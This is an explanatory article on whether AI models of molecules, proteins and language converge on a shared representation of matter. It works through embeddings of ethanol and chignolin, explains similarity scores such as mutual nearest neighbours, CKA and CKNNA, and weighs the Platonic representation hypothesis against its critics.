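# Do AI models of molecules, proteins and language converge on the same representation of matter?

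## The models, their embeddings and the hypothesis of a shared representation

Chemists, materials scientists and biologists now routinely use neural networks. A neural network is a program with up to billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training changes these parameters until the program's outputs match a set of examples. Some networks take a molecule as a line of text, while others take the positions of its atoms in space or the string of amino acids that makes up a protein. All of them turn the input into a list of numbers, called its *embedding*, which they use to compute an answer.

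Since 2024, researchers have compared embeddings from very different networks to test whether they represent the same substances as similar to each other. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared 59 networks and found a good deal of agreement. The agreement is harder to explain, since it may come from the nature of matter or from the data, approximations and designs that the networks share.

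### Ethanol in three kinds of model

Ethanol, the alcohol in drinks, has two carbon atoms, one oxygen and six hydrogens, which makes it small enough to follow by hand.

SMILES is a notation that writes a molecule as a line of text. The writer starts at any atom and follows the bonds, noting each atom along the way. Parentheses mark branches, digits mark where a ring closes, and ordinary hydrogens are left out. Ethanol is `CCO` when written from the end carbon, `OCC` from the oxygen, and `C(O)C` from the middle carbon. All three are correct, so chemists use software that always picks the same one, called the canonical SMILES.

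*Large-Scale Chemical Language Representations Capture Molecular Structure and Properties* (Ross, Belgodere and colleagues, 2021) describes MoLFormer, a network trained on 1.1 billion SMILES strings from the public databases PubChem and ZINC. Software splits each string into *tokens*, the units the network processes, which here are mostly single atoms and symbols. It hides some of the tokens, and the network learns to predict them from the rest. The training data contain no measured or calculated properties.

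Each token enters a stack of *layers* as a list of numbers. Each layer recomputes every token's list using the lists of the other tokens, so the final list for the oxygen in `CCO` depends on the two carbons before it. In MoLFormer each list has 768 entries. Ross and colleagues average the last layer's lists over all the tokens to get one embedding for the molecule. This averaging, called *pooling*, gives ethanol and a molecule of forty atoms embeddings of the same length, 768 numbers.

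The choice of layer matters because different layers hold different information. *What Does a Chemical Language Model Know About Molecules?* (Kenneth, Adams and colleagues, 2026) splits the internal activity of an openly released MoLFormer into separate features. In the early layers, many features track position in the string. Later layers have more features for atoms in particular chemical surroundings, such as the carbon–oxygen and carbon–nitrogen pairs that recur across many molecules. Valid but non-canonical SMILES disturbed the network's internal activity more than invalid strings did. This suggests that a string model's embeddings partly encode the notation, so `OCC` and `CCO` probably get somewhat different embeddings even though they are the same substance.

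An *interatomic potential* takes ethanol as a list of nine atoms, each with its element and three coordinates. In a geometry computed by Genevieve Duggan, the two carbons are 1.51 ångströms apart (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre) and the oxygen is 1.42 ångströms from the carbon it is bonded to. From this list, the potential predicts the energy of the arrangement and the force on each atom, which a simulation needs to move the atoms forward by a small step in time.

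*UMA* (Wood, Dzamba and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of potentials that Meta trained on about half a billion atomic structures. Each atom starts with an embedding that depends only on its element, so ethanol's two carbons start with the same embedding. In every layer, each atom receives numerical messages from all atoms less than 6 ångströms away, and its embedding is updated. Ethanol is under 4 ångströms across, so each atom receives messages from all eight others, and after the first layer the carbon next to the oxygen has a different embedding from the carbon at the end. A final block converts the atoms' embeddings into an energy. Edamadaka and colleagues averaged the atoms' embeddings to get a single embedding of the whole molecule.

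The energies and forces in the training data come from *density functional theory* (DFT). An exact quantum treatment of a molecule has to track all its electrons jointly, which quickly becomes unmanageable as their number grows. DFT instead works from the density of electrons at each point in space. One part of the energy has no known exact formula in terms of that density, so chemists choose among approximate ones, called functionals. Even with this simplification, the computing time for DFT grows with the cube of the number of atoms, while the time for a potential grows only in proportion to that number. According to Wood and colleagues, a calculation that takes hours with DFT takes less than a second with a potential.

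The energies used as training labels depend on the choice of functional. Duggan's calculation with the PBE0 functional gives ethanol a total energy of −154.923 hartree, the atomic unit of energy. Another entry in the same public database, ioChem-BD, used the PBE functional and gives −154.824. The gap is about 2.7 electronvolts, some sixty times the error of 0.043 electronvolts that Wood and colleagues list as a rough target for useful predictions of molecular energies. The two calculations also used different software, so the functional may not explain all of the gap, and much of such an offset cancels when chemists compare different arrangements of the same atoms. But a network trained on PBE energies learns to reproduce the values PBE gives. UMA's training data combine energies from several functionals, including PBE for inorganic materials and ωB97M-V for molecules, so Wood and colleagues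 had to add an input that specifies which functional's energies the network should predict.

A general language model, the kind behind chatbots, learns to predict the next token of ordinary text. In its training text, ethanol appears as a drink, a fuel and a disinfectant as well as a formula. Edamadaka and colleagues tested versions of DeepSeek R1, Qwen3 and GPT OSS. They gave each model either a line such as "SMILES: CCO" or a list of atomic numbers and coordinates, the same information a potential receives, but written out as text. They took the embeddings from the last hidden layer, before the model generated a reply.

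### A short protein in two kinds of model

A protein is a chain of amino acids, and biologists write each of the twenty common kinds as a letter. Chignolin is an artificial protein of only ten amino acids, written GYDPETGTWG. In water, the chain tends to bend back on itself into a hairpin.

A *protein language model* takes the letters. ESM-2, a widely used family of such models, treats each amino acid as a token. In training, as *Interpreting Latent Protein Language Model Features with Geometric Annotations* (2026) describes, about 15 per cent of the amino acids are hidden and the network predicts them from the context on both sides. For chignolin that would mean one or two letters. The smallest ESM-2 has six layers and 320 numbers per amino acid. The version that supplies protein embeddings to *TACFormer* (2026), a system for designing drug molecules, has 33 layers and 1,280 numbers. Pooling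 works as it does for MoLFormer. If $\mathbf{h}_i$ is the last layer's list for amino acid $i$ and the protein has $L$ of them, the embedding of the protein is

$$\mathbf{z} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\mathbf{h}_i ,$$

with $L = 10$ for chignolin. *Viral Proteins Reveal Geometry of Protein Language Models* (2026) uses the same average, leaving out the markers for the start and end of the sequence.

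A *protein structure model* such as ProteinMPNN or ESM-IF1 takes the positions of the backbone atoms, the repeating part that all amino acids have in common, and predicts which amino acid belongs at each place. Given only the backbone of chignolin's hairpin, it should predict G, then Y, then D, and so on. Both kinds of protein model therefore learn to predict amino acids, but from different inputs, so agreement between them is less surprising than agreement between MoLFormer and an interatomic potential, whose training tasks have nothing obvious in common. The structure model also works from a single fixed shape, whereas real chignolin moves, and only about 60 per cent of it is folded in magnetic-resonance measurements, according to *Modified Protein-Water Interactions in CHARMM36m for Thermodynamics and Kinetics of Proteins*.

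### Why researchers compare patterns and not numbers

MoLFormer gives ethanol 768 numbers, and other models give it lists of other lengths, so there is no way to match the entries up. Equal length would not help. Training starts from random parameters, and nothing in it determines which position in the list will carry which information. An invented example with two numbers per molecule shows the difficulty:

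| Molecule | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Ethanol | (3, 1) | (−1, 3) |
| Propanol | (3, 2) | (−2, 3) |
| Benzene | (−1, 3) | (−3, −1) |

Model B's embeddings are model A's rotated by a quarter turn, so B's embedding of ethanol has the same entries as A's embedding of benzene. A common way to score the similarity of two embeddings is the inner product, which multiplies their matching entries and adds the results. The quarter turn doesn't change these scores. In both models, ethanol and propanol, which are both alcohols, score 11, propanol and benzene score 3, and ethanol and benzene score 0. A later layer can undo the quarter turn, so the two models could also make identical predictions.

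Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, put this in general form. A representation is a function $f$ that assigns a list of $n$ numbers to each input. Its *kernel* is the table of similarities between inputs,

$$K(x_i, x_j) = \langle f(x_i), f(x_j)\rangle ,$$

where the angle brackets stand for the inner product. For any rotation $Q$, $\langle Qf(x_i), Qf(x_j)\rangle = \langle f(x_i), f(x_j)\rangle$, so turning the whole arrangement changes nothing in the table. The length of the embeddings drops out as well, because a thousand molecules give a table of a thousand rows and columns whatever $n$ is. *Alignment* is the degree to which two models' tables agree. Ilia Sucholutsky of New York University, in Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (2026), calls it "the similarity of similarities".

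Comparing two models that take different kinds of input requires a paired list, for example the same thousand molecules written once as SMILES and once as coordinates. Stretching the embeddings changes the table, unlike rotating them, even though a later layer can undo either just as easily. Two models can therefore hold the same information and still score as partly different, which is one reason several rival scores are in use.

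### The platonic representation hypothesis

Most of these comparisons draw on an idea from work on pictures and text. Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024 that networks with different training goals, data and kinds of input are "converging to a shared statistical model of reality in their representation spaces". This model is the joint probability distribution over the events that produce the data, roughly what happens in the world and what tends to happen together. A photograph and its caption, for example, are two projections of one event. They called the idea the Platonic representation hypothesis, after Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners know outside objects only by the shadows they cast on a wall. They suggested that networks converge because more tasks, larger networks and a bias towards simple solutions all leave fewer representations to choose from.

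The main experiment used language models from 2022 to 2024, which have since been superseded. Huh and colleagues took 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia, ran the pictures through vision models and the captions through language models, and listed each item's ten nearest neighbours in each model. The share of neighbours in common rose steadily as the language models got better at predicting text. It peaked at 0.16 out of 1, so the best pair of models shared between one and two neighbours in ten. Chance alone would give about one in a hundred. The team searched across layers for the best match, and when they used only the caption's last token instead of an average over all tokens, no strong signal appeared. They left open whether 0.16 means strong alignment plus noise or poor alignment. Alexei Efros of the University of California, Berkeley, an adviser to three of the four researchers,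 objected in Quanta Magazine that these captions and pictures carry very similar information by design, while most of what people see is hard to put into words.

Later work has narrowed the hypothesis. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) corrects the similarity scores for the width and depth of the networks. After the correction, most of the convergence in overall geometry disappears, but agreement about which inputs are near neighbours remains. The paper calls this narrower claim the Aristotelian representation hypothesis.

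Molecules are an unusual test case for the hypothesis. Huh and colleagues limited their argument to systems that perform well at many tasks, and gave protein structure prediction as an example of a special purpose for which a network might find its own shortcuts. A potential that predicts energies and forces is extremely specialised, so the hypothesis does not strictly predict that potentials will share a representation with other kinds of model. In another respect, molecules suit the hypothesis better than pictures do. Its mathematical argument holds exactly only when each kind of input preserves all the information in the underlying event. A caption cannot specify everything in a photograph, but the string `CCO` does specify ethanol's bonds. Edamadaka and colleagues point out that for small molecules near their lowest-energy shape, the bonds capture most of the information in the coordinates.

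### Three claims that are easy to confuse

Edamadaka and colleagues write in their abstract that potentials converge as they improve, "suggesting that foundation models learn a common underlying representation of physical reality". The second claim is much broader than the first, and both depend on a narrower one.

The weakest claim is that models are aligned, meaning that they arrange the same inputs more similarly than expected by chance. A single comparison of two models can establish this, but the alignment may have a trivial cause. If two networks both placed molecules mainly by size, they would agree about which molecules are close to ethanol even if neither represented much chemistry.

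Convergence is the claim that alignment grows as models get larger or more accurate. Testing it requires models ranging from weak to strong, because weak models could be as closely aligned with one another as strong ones are. Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models and found that those that solved more of a standard set of 19 tasks were also more closely aligned with one another.

The strongest claim is that the models converge on a representation of reality. Huh and colleagues borrow the name "Anna Karenina scenario", after Tolstoy's line about happy families, for the possibility that all successful networks represent the world in the same way. Their own hypothesis adds the condition that the shared representation reflects the world behind the data. More convergence of the same kind cannot show that this condition holds, because networks that share a dataset may grow alike by getting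 better at capturing its quirks. Agreement across different datasets is better evidence, and agreement across different kinds of data is better still.

Potentials can satisfy one of the last two claims without the other. If every potential trained on PBE energies improved until it gave ethanol exactly −154.824 hartree, they would agree completely, but the value would still be PBE's approximation to the energy of ethanol. Agreement between a potential and MoLFormer is harder to attribute to PBE, because MoLFormer's training strings contain no energies from any functional.

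## How similarity is measured, and how the scores can mislead

A claim that MoLFormer and an interatomic potential arrange molecules similarly rests on a score, and the common scores measure different things. Some depend only on each molecule's closest neighbours, while others use every pair of molecules. Most also give unrelated models a score above zero. A set of six molecules is small enough to calculate the scores by hand.

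### Counting shared neighbours

Suppose, in an invented example, that two models each assign a single number to six molecules. One of them, phenol, has both a benzene ring and the OH group found in alcohols. Model A gives phenol a number close to those of the other ring compounds, while model B gives it a number closer to those of the alcohols.

| Molecule | Model A | Model B | Two nearest in A | Two nearest in B | Shared |
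|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Methanol | 0 | 0 | ethanol, propanol | ethanol, propanol | 2 |
| Ethanol | 2 | 1 | methanol, propanol | methanol, propanol | 2 |
| Propanol | 5 | 4 | ethanol, methanol | phenol, ethanol | 1 |
| Phenol | 12 | 6 | benzene, toluene | propanol, ethanol | 0 |
| Benzene | 13 | 13 | phenol, toluene | toluene, phenol | 2 |
| Toluene | 16 | 18 | benzene, phenol | benzene, phenol | 2 |

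The *mutual k-nearest-neighbour score* is the average share of neighbours that the two lists have in common. If $N_A(i)$ and $N_B(i)$ are the sets of the $k$ inputs closest to input $i$ in each model, and there are $n$ inputs, then

$$\mathrm{mKNN}_k=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_A(i)\cap N_B(i)|}{k}.$$

Here $k=2$, and the lists share 9 entries out of 12, so the score is 0.75.

Unrelated models would also score well on so few molecules. Each molecule has five possible neighbours. If model B's two neighbours were chosen at random, each of model A's two would have a 2 in 5 chance of being among them. For $k$ neighbours among $n$ items, the score expected by chance is $k/(n-1)$, which is 0.4 here and about 0.01 in the image–text experiment of Huh and colleagues.

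### Comparing every pair

*Centered kernel alignment* (CKA) starts from each model's kernel, its table of inner products. Centring the table means subtracting the average of each row and each column and adding back the overall average. If $\bar K$ and $\bar L$ are the centred tables of the two models, then

$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{\sum_{i,j}\bar K_{ij}\,\bar L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}\bar K_{ij}^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}\bar L_{ij}^2}} .$$

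The result runs from 0 to 1. Enlarging all of a model's embeddings by the same factor leaves it unchanged, as rotating them does.

When every embedding is a single number, the formula gives the square of the ordinary correlation. In the example, model A's numbers average 8 and model B's average 7. With the averages subtracted, the products of matching numbers add up to 215, and the squares add up to 214 for A and 252 for B. CKA is therefore $215^2/(214\times252)$, or 0.86.

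Moving benzene and toluene further out in model B, from 13 and 18 to 43 and 48, changes no neighbour list, so the neighbour score stays at 0.75, but CKA falls to 0.69. Conversely, if two models separate the same few large groups of molecules by wide gaps, CKA will be high even when the order inside each group is completely different and the neighbour score is low.

*CKNNA* is a compromise between the two. It keeps the products in CKA but counts only pairs that are close neighbours in both models. Let $\alpha_{ij}$ be 1 if $j$ is among the $k$ nearest neighbours of $i$ in both models, and 0 otherwise. Then

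$$\mathrm{Align}(K,L)=\sum_{i,j}\alpha_{ij}\,\bar K_{ij}\,\bar L_{ij},\qquad
\mathrm{CKNNA}=\frac{\mathrm{Align}(K,L)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Align}(K,K)\,\mathrm{Align}(L,L)}} .$$

In $\mathrm{Align}(K,K)$ both sets of neighbours come from the same model, so all of that model's neighbour pairs count. For the six molecules in the table, CKNNA is 0.77. Published versions differ in whether they centre the table before or after dropping the other pairs, so values from different papers may not be exactly comparable.

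### Three further measures

Edamadaka and colleagues used CKNNA as their main score in the 59-model study and added three others.

*Distance correlation* has the same form as CKA, but it uses tables of straight-line distances between embeddings instead of inner products. It includes every pair of inputs, however far apart their embeddings are.

*Intrinsic dimension* is the number of independent directions needed to describe how a model's embeddings vary. Embeddings with 768 entries each may all lie close to a curved surface of only five dimensions. One way to estimate the dimension is to compare the distances from each input to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. In $d$ dimensions, the second neighbour is more than twice as far away as the first for about $2^{-d}$ of the inputs. That fraction is half on a line and about one in a thousand in ten dimensions, where the two neighbours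 are usually almost equally far away. Intrinsic dimension is measured for each model separately, so two models can both have dimension five and still place different molecules close together. Equal dimensions are therefore weak evidence of a shared representation.

*Information imbalance* has a direction. To go from model A to model B, take each input's nearest neighbour in A and find its rank in B, where rank 1 means that it is the nearest there too. The imbalance is approximately

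$$\Delta(A\to B)\approx\frac{2}{n}\times(\text{average rank in } B).$$

An imbalance near 0 from A to B means that nearness in A predicts nearness in B, and a value of 1 means it doesn't. If model A encodes both the size and the polarity of a molecule, while model B encodes only size, molecules that are close in A will also be close in B. But many molecules that are close in B will differ in polarity and so be far apart in A. The imbalance will therefore be low from A to B and high from B to A. A symmetric score such as CKA can't show this difference because it is the same in both directions.

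### How unrelated models come to look alike

The chance level of CKA is less obvious than that of the neighbour score. When embeddings are random and have far more entries than there are inputs, any two of them are almost at right angles, so their inner product is small compared with that of an embedding with itself. Each model's table then has large numbers along the diagonal and small ones everywhere else. Two such tables look alike even if the models have nothing in common.

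*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, by Gröger, Wen and Brbić, shows that chance CKA grows roughly in proportion to the width of the embeddings (the number of entries in each) divided by the number of inputs. The effect persists when the models do share something. For a simple random model, the paper proves that CKA approaches 1 as the width grows with the number of inputs fixed, whatever the true similarity.

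Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, use an exact formula for the average CKA when the inputs of one model are paired at random with those of the other:

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{CKA}]=\frac{\sqrt{p_A\,p_B}}{n-1},\qquad p=\frac{\left(\sum_i \bar K_{ii}\right)^2}{\sum_{i,j}\bar K_{ij}^2}.$$

A model's effective dimension, $p$, can't exceed its width, and it is close to 1 when a single direction accounts for most of the variation. In the six-molecule example, $p$ is exactly 1 for both models, so chance CKA is 1/5. A sample of 1,024 random embeddings that vary equally in 768 directions has an effective dimension of about 440, so chance CKA is about 0.43. The neighbour score with $k=10$ has a chance level of 0.01 on the same data, whatever the width.

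Searching across layers for the best match, as Huh and colleagues did, can also inflate scores. A 12-layer model and a 32-layer model have 384 possible pairs of layers, and the highest of 384 chance scores will be well above a typical one. Larger models tend to be both wider and deeper, so both effects can make alignment appear to increase with size.

Gröger and colleagues correct for this with *null calibration*. They keep one model's embeddings in place, shuffle which input each of the other model's embeddings belongs to, and compute the score again. After 200 shuffles they sort the 200 chance scores together with the real one and take the 191st as a threshold $\tau$, so that about 5 per cent lie above it. For a score $s$ with a maximum of 1, the calibrated score is

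$$s_{\mathrm{cal}}=\max\!\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right).$$

With a threshold of 0.40, a raw CKA of 0.50 becomes 0.17 after calibration, and a perfect 1 stays 1. If the reported score is the best over many layers, each shuffle has to repeat the search over those layers, because calibrating each pair of layers separately and then picking the highest score still leaves some inflation.

The procedure assumes that the inputs are interchangeable. If they come in groups, such as several distorted copies of one crystal, the shuffling has to take the groups into account. The procedure also doesn't correct for trivial causes of agreement, such as molecular size, because shuffling removes the match in size along with every other match.

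### Which trends survive calibration

Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to Huh and colleagues' experiment, with 204 pairs of vision and language models. They calculated how strongly each score rose with the language model's ability.

| Score | Correlation with ability, raw | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours, k = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
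| CKNNA, k = 10 | 0.87 | 0.87 |

The figures describe the trend in alignment, not its amount. All 204 pairs scored significantly above chance on both CKA and the neighbour score, but the tendency of CKA to rise with ability largely disappeared. A version of CKA that responds mainly to short distances showed no alignment after calibration, which suggests that the models place the same inputs close together, but not at the same distances. This is the basis of the Aristotelian representation hypothesis. The Platonic hypothesis implies the Aristotelian one, because models with identical geometry would have identical neighbours, but the reverse does not follow.

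Shi and colleagues dispute the negative half of this result. When calibration covers a search over layers, the threshold depends on the layers with the largest effective dimension. In some families of language models, this dimension grows so fast with model size that subtracting the threshold can reverse a real trend. In the LLaMA-1 family, the correlation between model size and CKA fell from 0.68 to −0.85 after calibration. In the Pythia family, where raw CKA grew faster than the threshold, the correlation fell only from 0.93 to 0.89. When they fixed the layer in advance, at the middle or end of the network, and prepared the embeddings as Huh and colleagues had, the calibrated trend kept its direction in all four families they tested.

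Two of the four model families had only three sizes each, too few for a statistically significant trend. The results also depended heavily on how the embeddings were prepared. In the BLOOMZ family at middle depth, leaving out the step that clips extreme values turned a positive trend into a negative one for both CKA and the neighbour score.

The two groups also report different results for a version of CKA that leaves out the diagonal. Chance level for this version is zero at any width, so calibration should have little effect. Shi and colleagues found that calibration changed the trend by at most 0.06, whereas Gröger and colleagues found that it fell from 0.65 to −0.01. Some of the difference may arise because one group measured trends within families by size and the other measured them across families by ability. For now, the claim that overall geometry does not converge is much less secure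 than the claim that neighbourhoods converge.

### What happens when the collection grows

Neighbour scores can also mislead, because a picture's nearest neighbour among 1,023 others may not be very similar to it. Two models can then pick the same neighbour simply because it is the only reasonable choice.

*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) tested how the similarity score changes as the collection from which each model picks neighbours grows. The queries were the same 1,024 captioned pictures throughout, and the models were DINOv2 for vision and OpenLLaMA-3B for language. When each model picked 10 neighbours per query ($k=10$), the score fell from 0.135 with a collection of 1,024 items to 0.008 with 15 million. With $k=1$, it fell from 0.058 to 0.001.

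Both models found closer neighbours in the larger collections. Going from 1,024 to a million items raised the average similarity between a picture and its nearest neighbour from 0.80 to 0.91, where 1 means that their embeddings point in the same direction. But the two models found different neighbours. For a photograph of a car, for example, a vision model may pick another car in the same pose, while a language model may pick a caption about the same make of car.

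A score of 0.008 is about 12,000 times the chance level for 15 million items, so the remaining agreement is not due to chance. Koepke and colleagues reply that chance is the wrong baseline for a claim of convergence, since identical representations would agree on neighbours at every scale. As a control, they compared pairs of models of the same kind. At every collection size, two sizes of OpenLLaMA agreed on the single nearest neighbour for 59 to 62 per cent of items, and two sizes of DINOv2 did so for 35 to 45 per cent. Such pairs lost at most half of their agreement, while the image–text pair lost about 98 per cent. Models of the same family share much of their training, but agreement between DINOv2 and CLIP, vision models from different families, was also far more stable than agreement between the image–text pair.

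Koepke and colleagues also checked whether poor captions caused the drop in scores. They had a language model write new descriptions of around 500 words each for a million pictures. These descriptions raised the scores, but the scores still dropped as the collection grew. Choosing the best layers again at each size did not change this pattern.

The image–text score did stay steady when $k$ grew with the collection, so that it always covered 1 per cent of the items. Shi and colleagues explain that enlarging the collection with $k$ fixed shrinks each neighbourhood, so the score compares the models over shorter distances. The ratio $k/n$, where $n$ is the number of items, matters most. In their test on up to 16,384 pictures, typical scores for $k=10$ and $k=100$ differed by no more than 4 per cent at the same ratio, although scores for $k=1$ differed by up to 19 per cent.

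### Local or coarse agreement

This led to a dispute about what kind of agreement survives calibration. Gröger and colleagues call it local, because it concerns near neighbours and not the overall geometry. Koepke and colleagues point out that ten neighbours out of 1,024 is about 1 per cent of the collection, which is the scale at which their own image–text scores stay steady. They argue that a neighbourhood of that size is little more than a broad category, such as cars or buildings. If so, the "local" agreement that survives calibration and the "global" agreement that disappears both reflect the same coarse overlap.

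Their evidence comes from ImageNet, a set of pictures sorted into a thousand classes, paired with long machine-written captions. They compared image–text agreement with the agreement between two vision models, which serves as a realistic ceiling. Image–text agreement reached 83 to 92 per cent of that ceiling when measured by calibrated CKA, but only 51 to 58 per cent when measured by a rank correlation of all pairwise distances. CKA gives most weight to the few directions in which embeddings vary most, while a rank correlation weights every comparison equally. The rank correlation was 0.75 when they kept only each model's three strongest directions, and 0.55 when they kept all of them. The weaker directions were similar between two vision models and between two language models, so they were not noise.

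The two positions are closer than their wording suggests. Gröger and colleagues mostly ask whether a score rises with model ability, while Koepke and colleagues mostly ask how high it is and at what scale. Vision and language models overlap in which inputs they place within the nearest 1 per cent, and this overlap rises with the ability of the language models that Huh and colleagues studied. When the comparison uses only the 10 nearest neighbours among a million items ($k=10$), the overlap no longer rises with ability. The Aristotelian hypothesis specifies no scale, but for pictures and text the evidence supports it only for fairly large neighbourhoods.

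### Applying the criticisms to 50,000 structures

Edamadaka and colleagues sampled 50,000 structures from each of their main collections of molecules and materials, set $k$ to 25 and compared only the last hidden layer of each model. Some of the criticisms from image–text work apply to this design much more than others.

Width is a minor concern. Effective dimension can't exceed width, so chance CKA is at most the width divided by $n-1$. That limit is 0.015 for two models of width 768, such as MoLFormer, and 0.064 for two of width 3,200, such as OpenLLaMA-3B. CKNNA should have a lower chance level, because it counts only pairs that appear in both neighbour lists, and random lists of 25 share about one entry in 2,000. One plot that may be an exception shows distance correlation against the error in predicted energies for small molecules. Its caption gives a sample of 1,000 structures, and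 if the distance correlations also come from that smaller sample, the width of the models could have raised some of them noticeably.

Edamadaka and colleagues used only the last layer of each model, so a search across layers could not have affected the scores. But the last layer is the one most closely tied to a model's training task, and two models may match better in a middle layer, so the scores may understate how much the models have in common. The team also scaled each embedding so that its largest entry was 1. This step is worth checking, because the reversal in the BLOOMZ family shows that such choices can matter.

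The density criticism needs more care, and the ratio $k/n$ is the place to start.

| Comparison | Inputs | k | Share of the collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huh and colleagues; Gröger and colleagues | 1,024 | 10 | 1 in 102 |
| Edamadaka and colleagues | 50,000 | 25 | 1 in 2,000 |
| Koepke and colleagues, largest test | 15 million | 10 | 1 in 1.5 million |

The study of matter therefore used neighbourhoods about twenty times finer than those in the original image–text experiment. To match the 1 per cent scale, it would have needed $k=500$. Its scores can't be dismissed as agreement about the nearest 1 per cent, but the finest image–text tests used a much finer scale.

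Edamadaka and colleagues also varied $k$ from 2 to 2,500, so that a neighbourhood covered between 1 in 25,000 and 1 in 20 of the structures. CKNNA rose steadily with $k$, and the order of the model pairs hardly changed. Since what mainly matters is the ratio of $k$ to the size of the collection, varying $k$ is a reasonable substitute for enlarging the collection. But they ran the test on sAlex, a collection of crystals, and the string models in the study were trained on molecules. The test therefore mostly compares potentials with other potentials, which is like comparing two vision models. Comparing a string model with a potential is more like comparing pictures with captions, and testing that would mean repeating the experiment on molecules.

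How close the neighbours are depends on the kind of inputs as well as their number. Koepke and colleagues found that 1,000 ImageNet pictures, one per class, had neighbours about as close as those in a million Wikipedia pictures. QM9, the dataset used to compare the string models and potentials, contains only very small organic molecules. Its 50,000 structures probably lie much closer together than 50,000 arbitrary molecules would, which would make it harder for models to agree on neighbours.

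QM9 also differs from pictures and captions in how its inputs are paired. Neighbour scores work best when each input in one form matches exactly one in the other. When Koepke and colleagues increased the number of pictures per caption from one to twelve, the neighbour score for $k=10$ fell from 0.119 to 0.012, while CKA stayed between 0.63 and 0.66. The neighbour score fell because pictures with the same caption filled each other's neighbour lists. QM9 avoids this problem because it lists one shape per molecule, close to the lowest-energy shape. If a dataset had many shapes per molecule, an interatomic potential would receive many inputs for each SMILES string, and the neighbour score would drop even if neither model had changed.

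## Theoretical arguments for and against convergence

A score can show that two models agree about molecules, but not why. Most theories that try to explain the agreement come from work on pictures and text, and some of their assumptions fit molecules badly.

### Three pressures towards a shared solution

Huh and colleagues proposed three reasons why networks might converge. One is that every task and every training example rules out some representations, leaving fewer that a network can use. A network trained only to predict molecular mass can give propanol and acetic acid almost the same embedding, because both have a mass of about 60 atomic mass units. If the network is also trained to predict acidity, it must separate them. An interatomic potential predicts only energies and forces, but it may be trained to do so for half a billion structures, so the constraint could still be considerable.

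Another reason to expect convergence is that larger networks have more capacity. If one representation is best for a given training goal, a larger network is more likely to be able to express it. Two large networks can therefore both learn that representation, where smaller ones may learn different approximations of it. This assumes that there is a single best representation and that different training goals share it.

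Greater capacity alone could also make models diverge, because a larger network has more ways to fit the same data. Huh and colleagues therefore add a third pressure, a bias towards simple solutions, which they hypothesize grows with network size. Deep networks tend to find simple fits even when the training objective does not reward simplicity. The argument for convergence depends heavily on this bias, because networks that give identical answers can still represent their inputs differently.

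### From co-occurrence to a shared table of similarities

The three pressures don't specify what networks converge to. Huh and colleagues address this question with a mathematical argument about *contrastive learning*, which trains a network to distinguish pairs of observations that occurred together from pairs put together at random.

They imagine a world made of a sequence of separate events. Let $P(a)$ be the frequency of observation $a$, and $P_{\mathrm{co}}(a,b)$ the probability that a pair of observations taken close together in time consists of $a$ and $b$. In training, a share $p$ of the pairs are genuine and the rest are random. The log odds that the pair $(a,b)$ is genuine are then

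$$\log\frac{p\,P_{\mathrm{co}}(a,b)}{(1-p)\,P(a)P(b)}=\log\frac{P_{\mathrm{co}}(a,b)}{P(a)P(b)}+c ,$$

where $c$ depends only on $p$. The first term on the right is the *pointwise mutual information* (PMI) of $a$ and $b$. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 per cent of observations are of ethanol and 20 per cent are of water. Random pairing would produce ethanol followed by water 2 per cent of the time. If the real figure is 6 per cent, the PMI is $\log 3$, or about 1.1. A negative PMI means that two things occur together less often than chance would have it.

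The network scores each pair by the inner product of its two embeddings, and its training loss is lowest when this score equals the log odds. At the optimum, therefore,

$$\langle f(a),f(b)\rangle=\mathrm{PMI}(a,b)+c .$$

The left side is an entry in the model's kernel, so the kernel has become a table of PMI values.

The last step extends the result from one kind of data to another. Huh and colleagues assume that each kind of observation is a fixed, one-to-one function of the event behind it. Every event then has exactly one picture and one caption, and no two events share either. Replacing events with their pictures or captions only relabels them, so the probabilities and PMI values stay the same. A picture model and a caption model that both reach their optimum will therefore have the same kernel, up to a constant.

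To check this on real data, the team compared three maps of colour with a standard map of human colour perception. They built one from the PMI of pixels lying within four pixels of each other in small photographs, and the other two from the embeddings of 20 colour words in two language models. After rotation and rescaling, all three roughly matched the human map. One of the language models had learned by filling in hidden words rather than by contrastive training, which suggests that the result may extend beyond the case in the proof.

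Not every table of PMI values can be reproduced as inner products of embeddings. Huh and colleagues prove that suitable embeddings exist if the world is "smooth" enough, but their condition is demanding. For a thousand equally common events that co-occur about half as often as chance would predict, all PMI values between different events must lie within about 0.007 of one another. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and they argue that models could converge without representing the table exactly.

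Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026) are more doubtful in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*. They know of no evidence that a PMI table covering billions of items can be compressed into embeddings with at most a few thousand entries each. During training, popular contrastive models also adjust a scaling factor that the derivation holds fixed, which changes the optimum. And different datasets may have different PMI tables.

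### Molecules and the assumptions of the derivation

The one-to-one assumption fails for molecules in both directions. Ethanol has several valid SMILES strings, though canonical SMILES removes that problem. It is harder to fix the fact that a single string can describe several shapes. Butane (`CCCC`), for example, can twist around its middle bond into a stretched or bent shape without changing its string.

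The effect on the kernel follows from the definitions. If a string $s$ covers several shapes $s_i$, and $w_i$ is the share of each shape, then

$$\frac{P_{\mathrm{co}}(s,b)}{P(s)P(b)}=\sum_i w_i\,\frac{P_{\mathrm{co}}(s_i,b)}{P(s_i)P(b)} .$$

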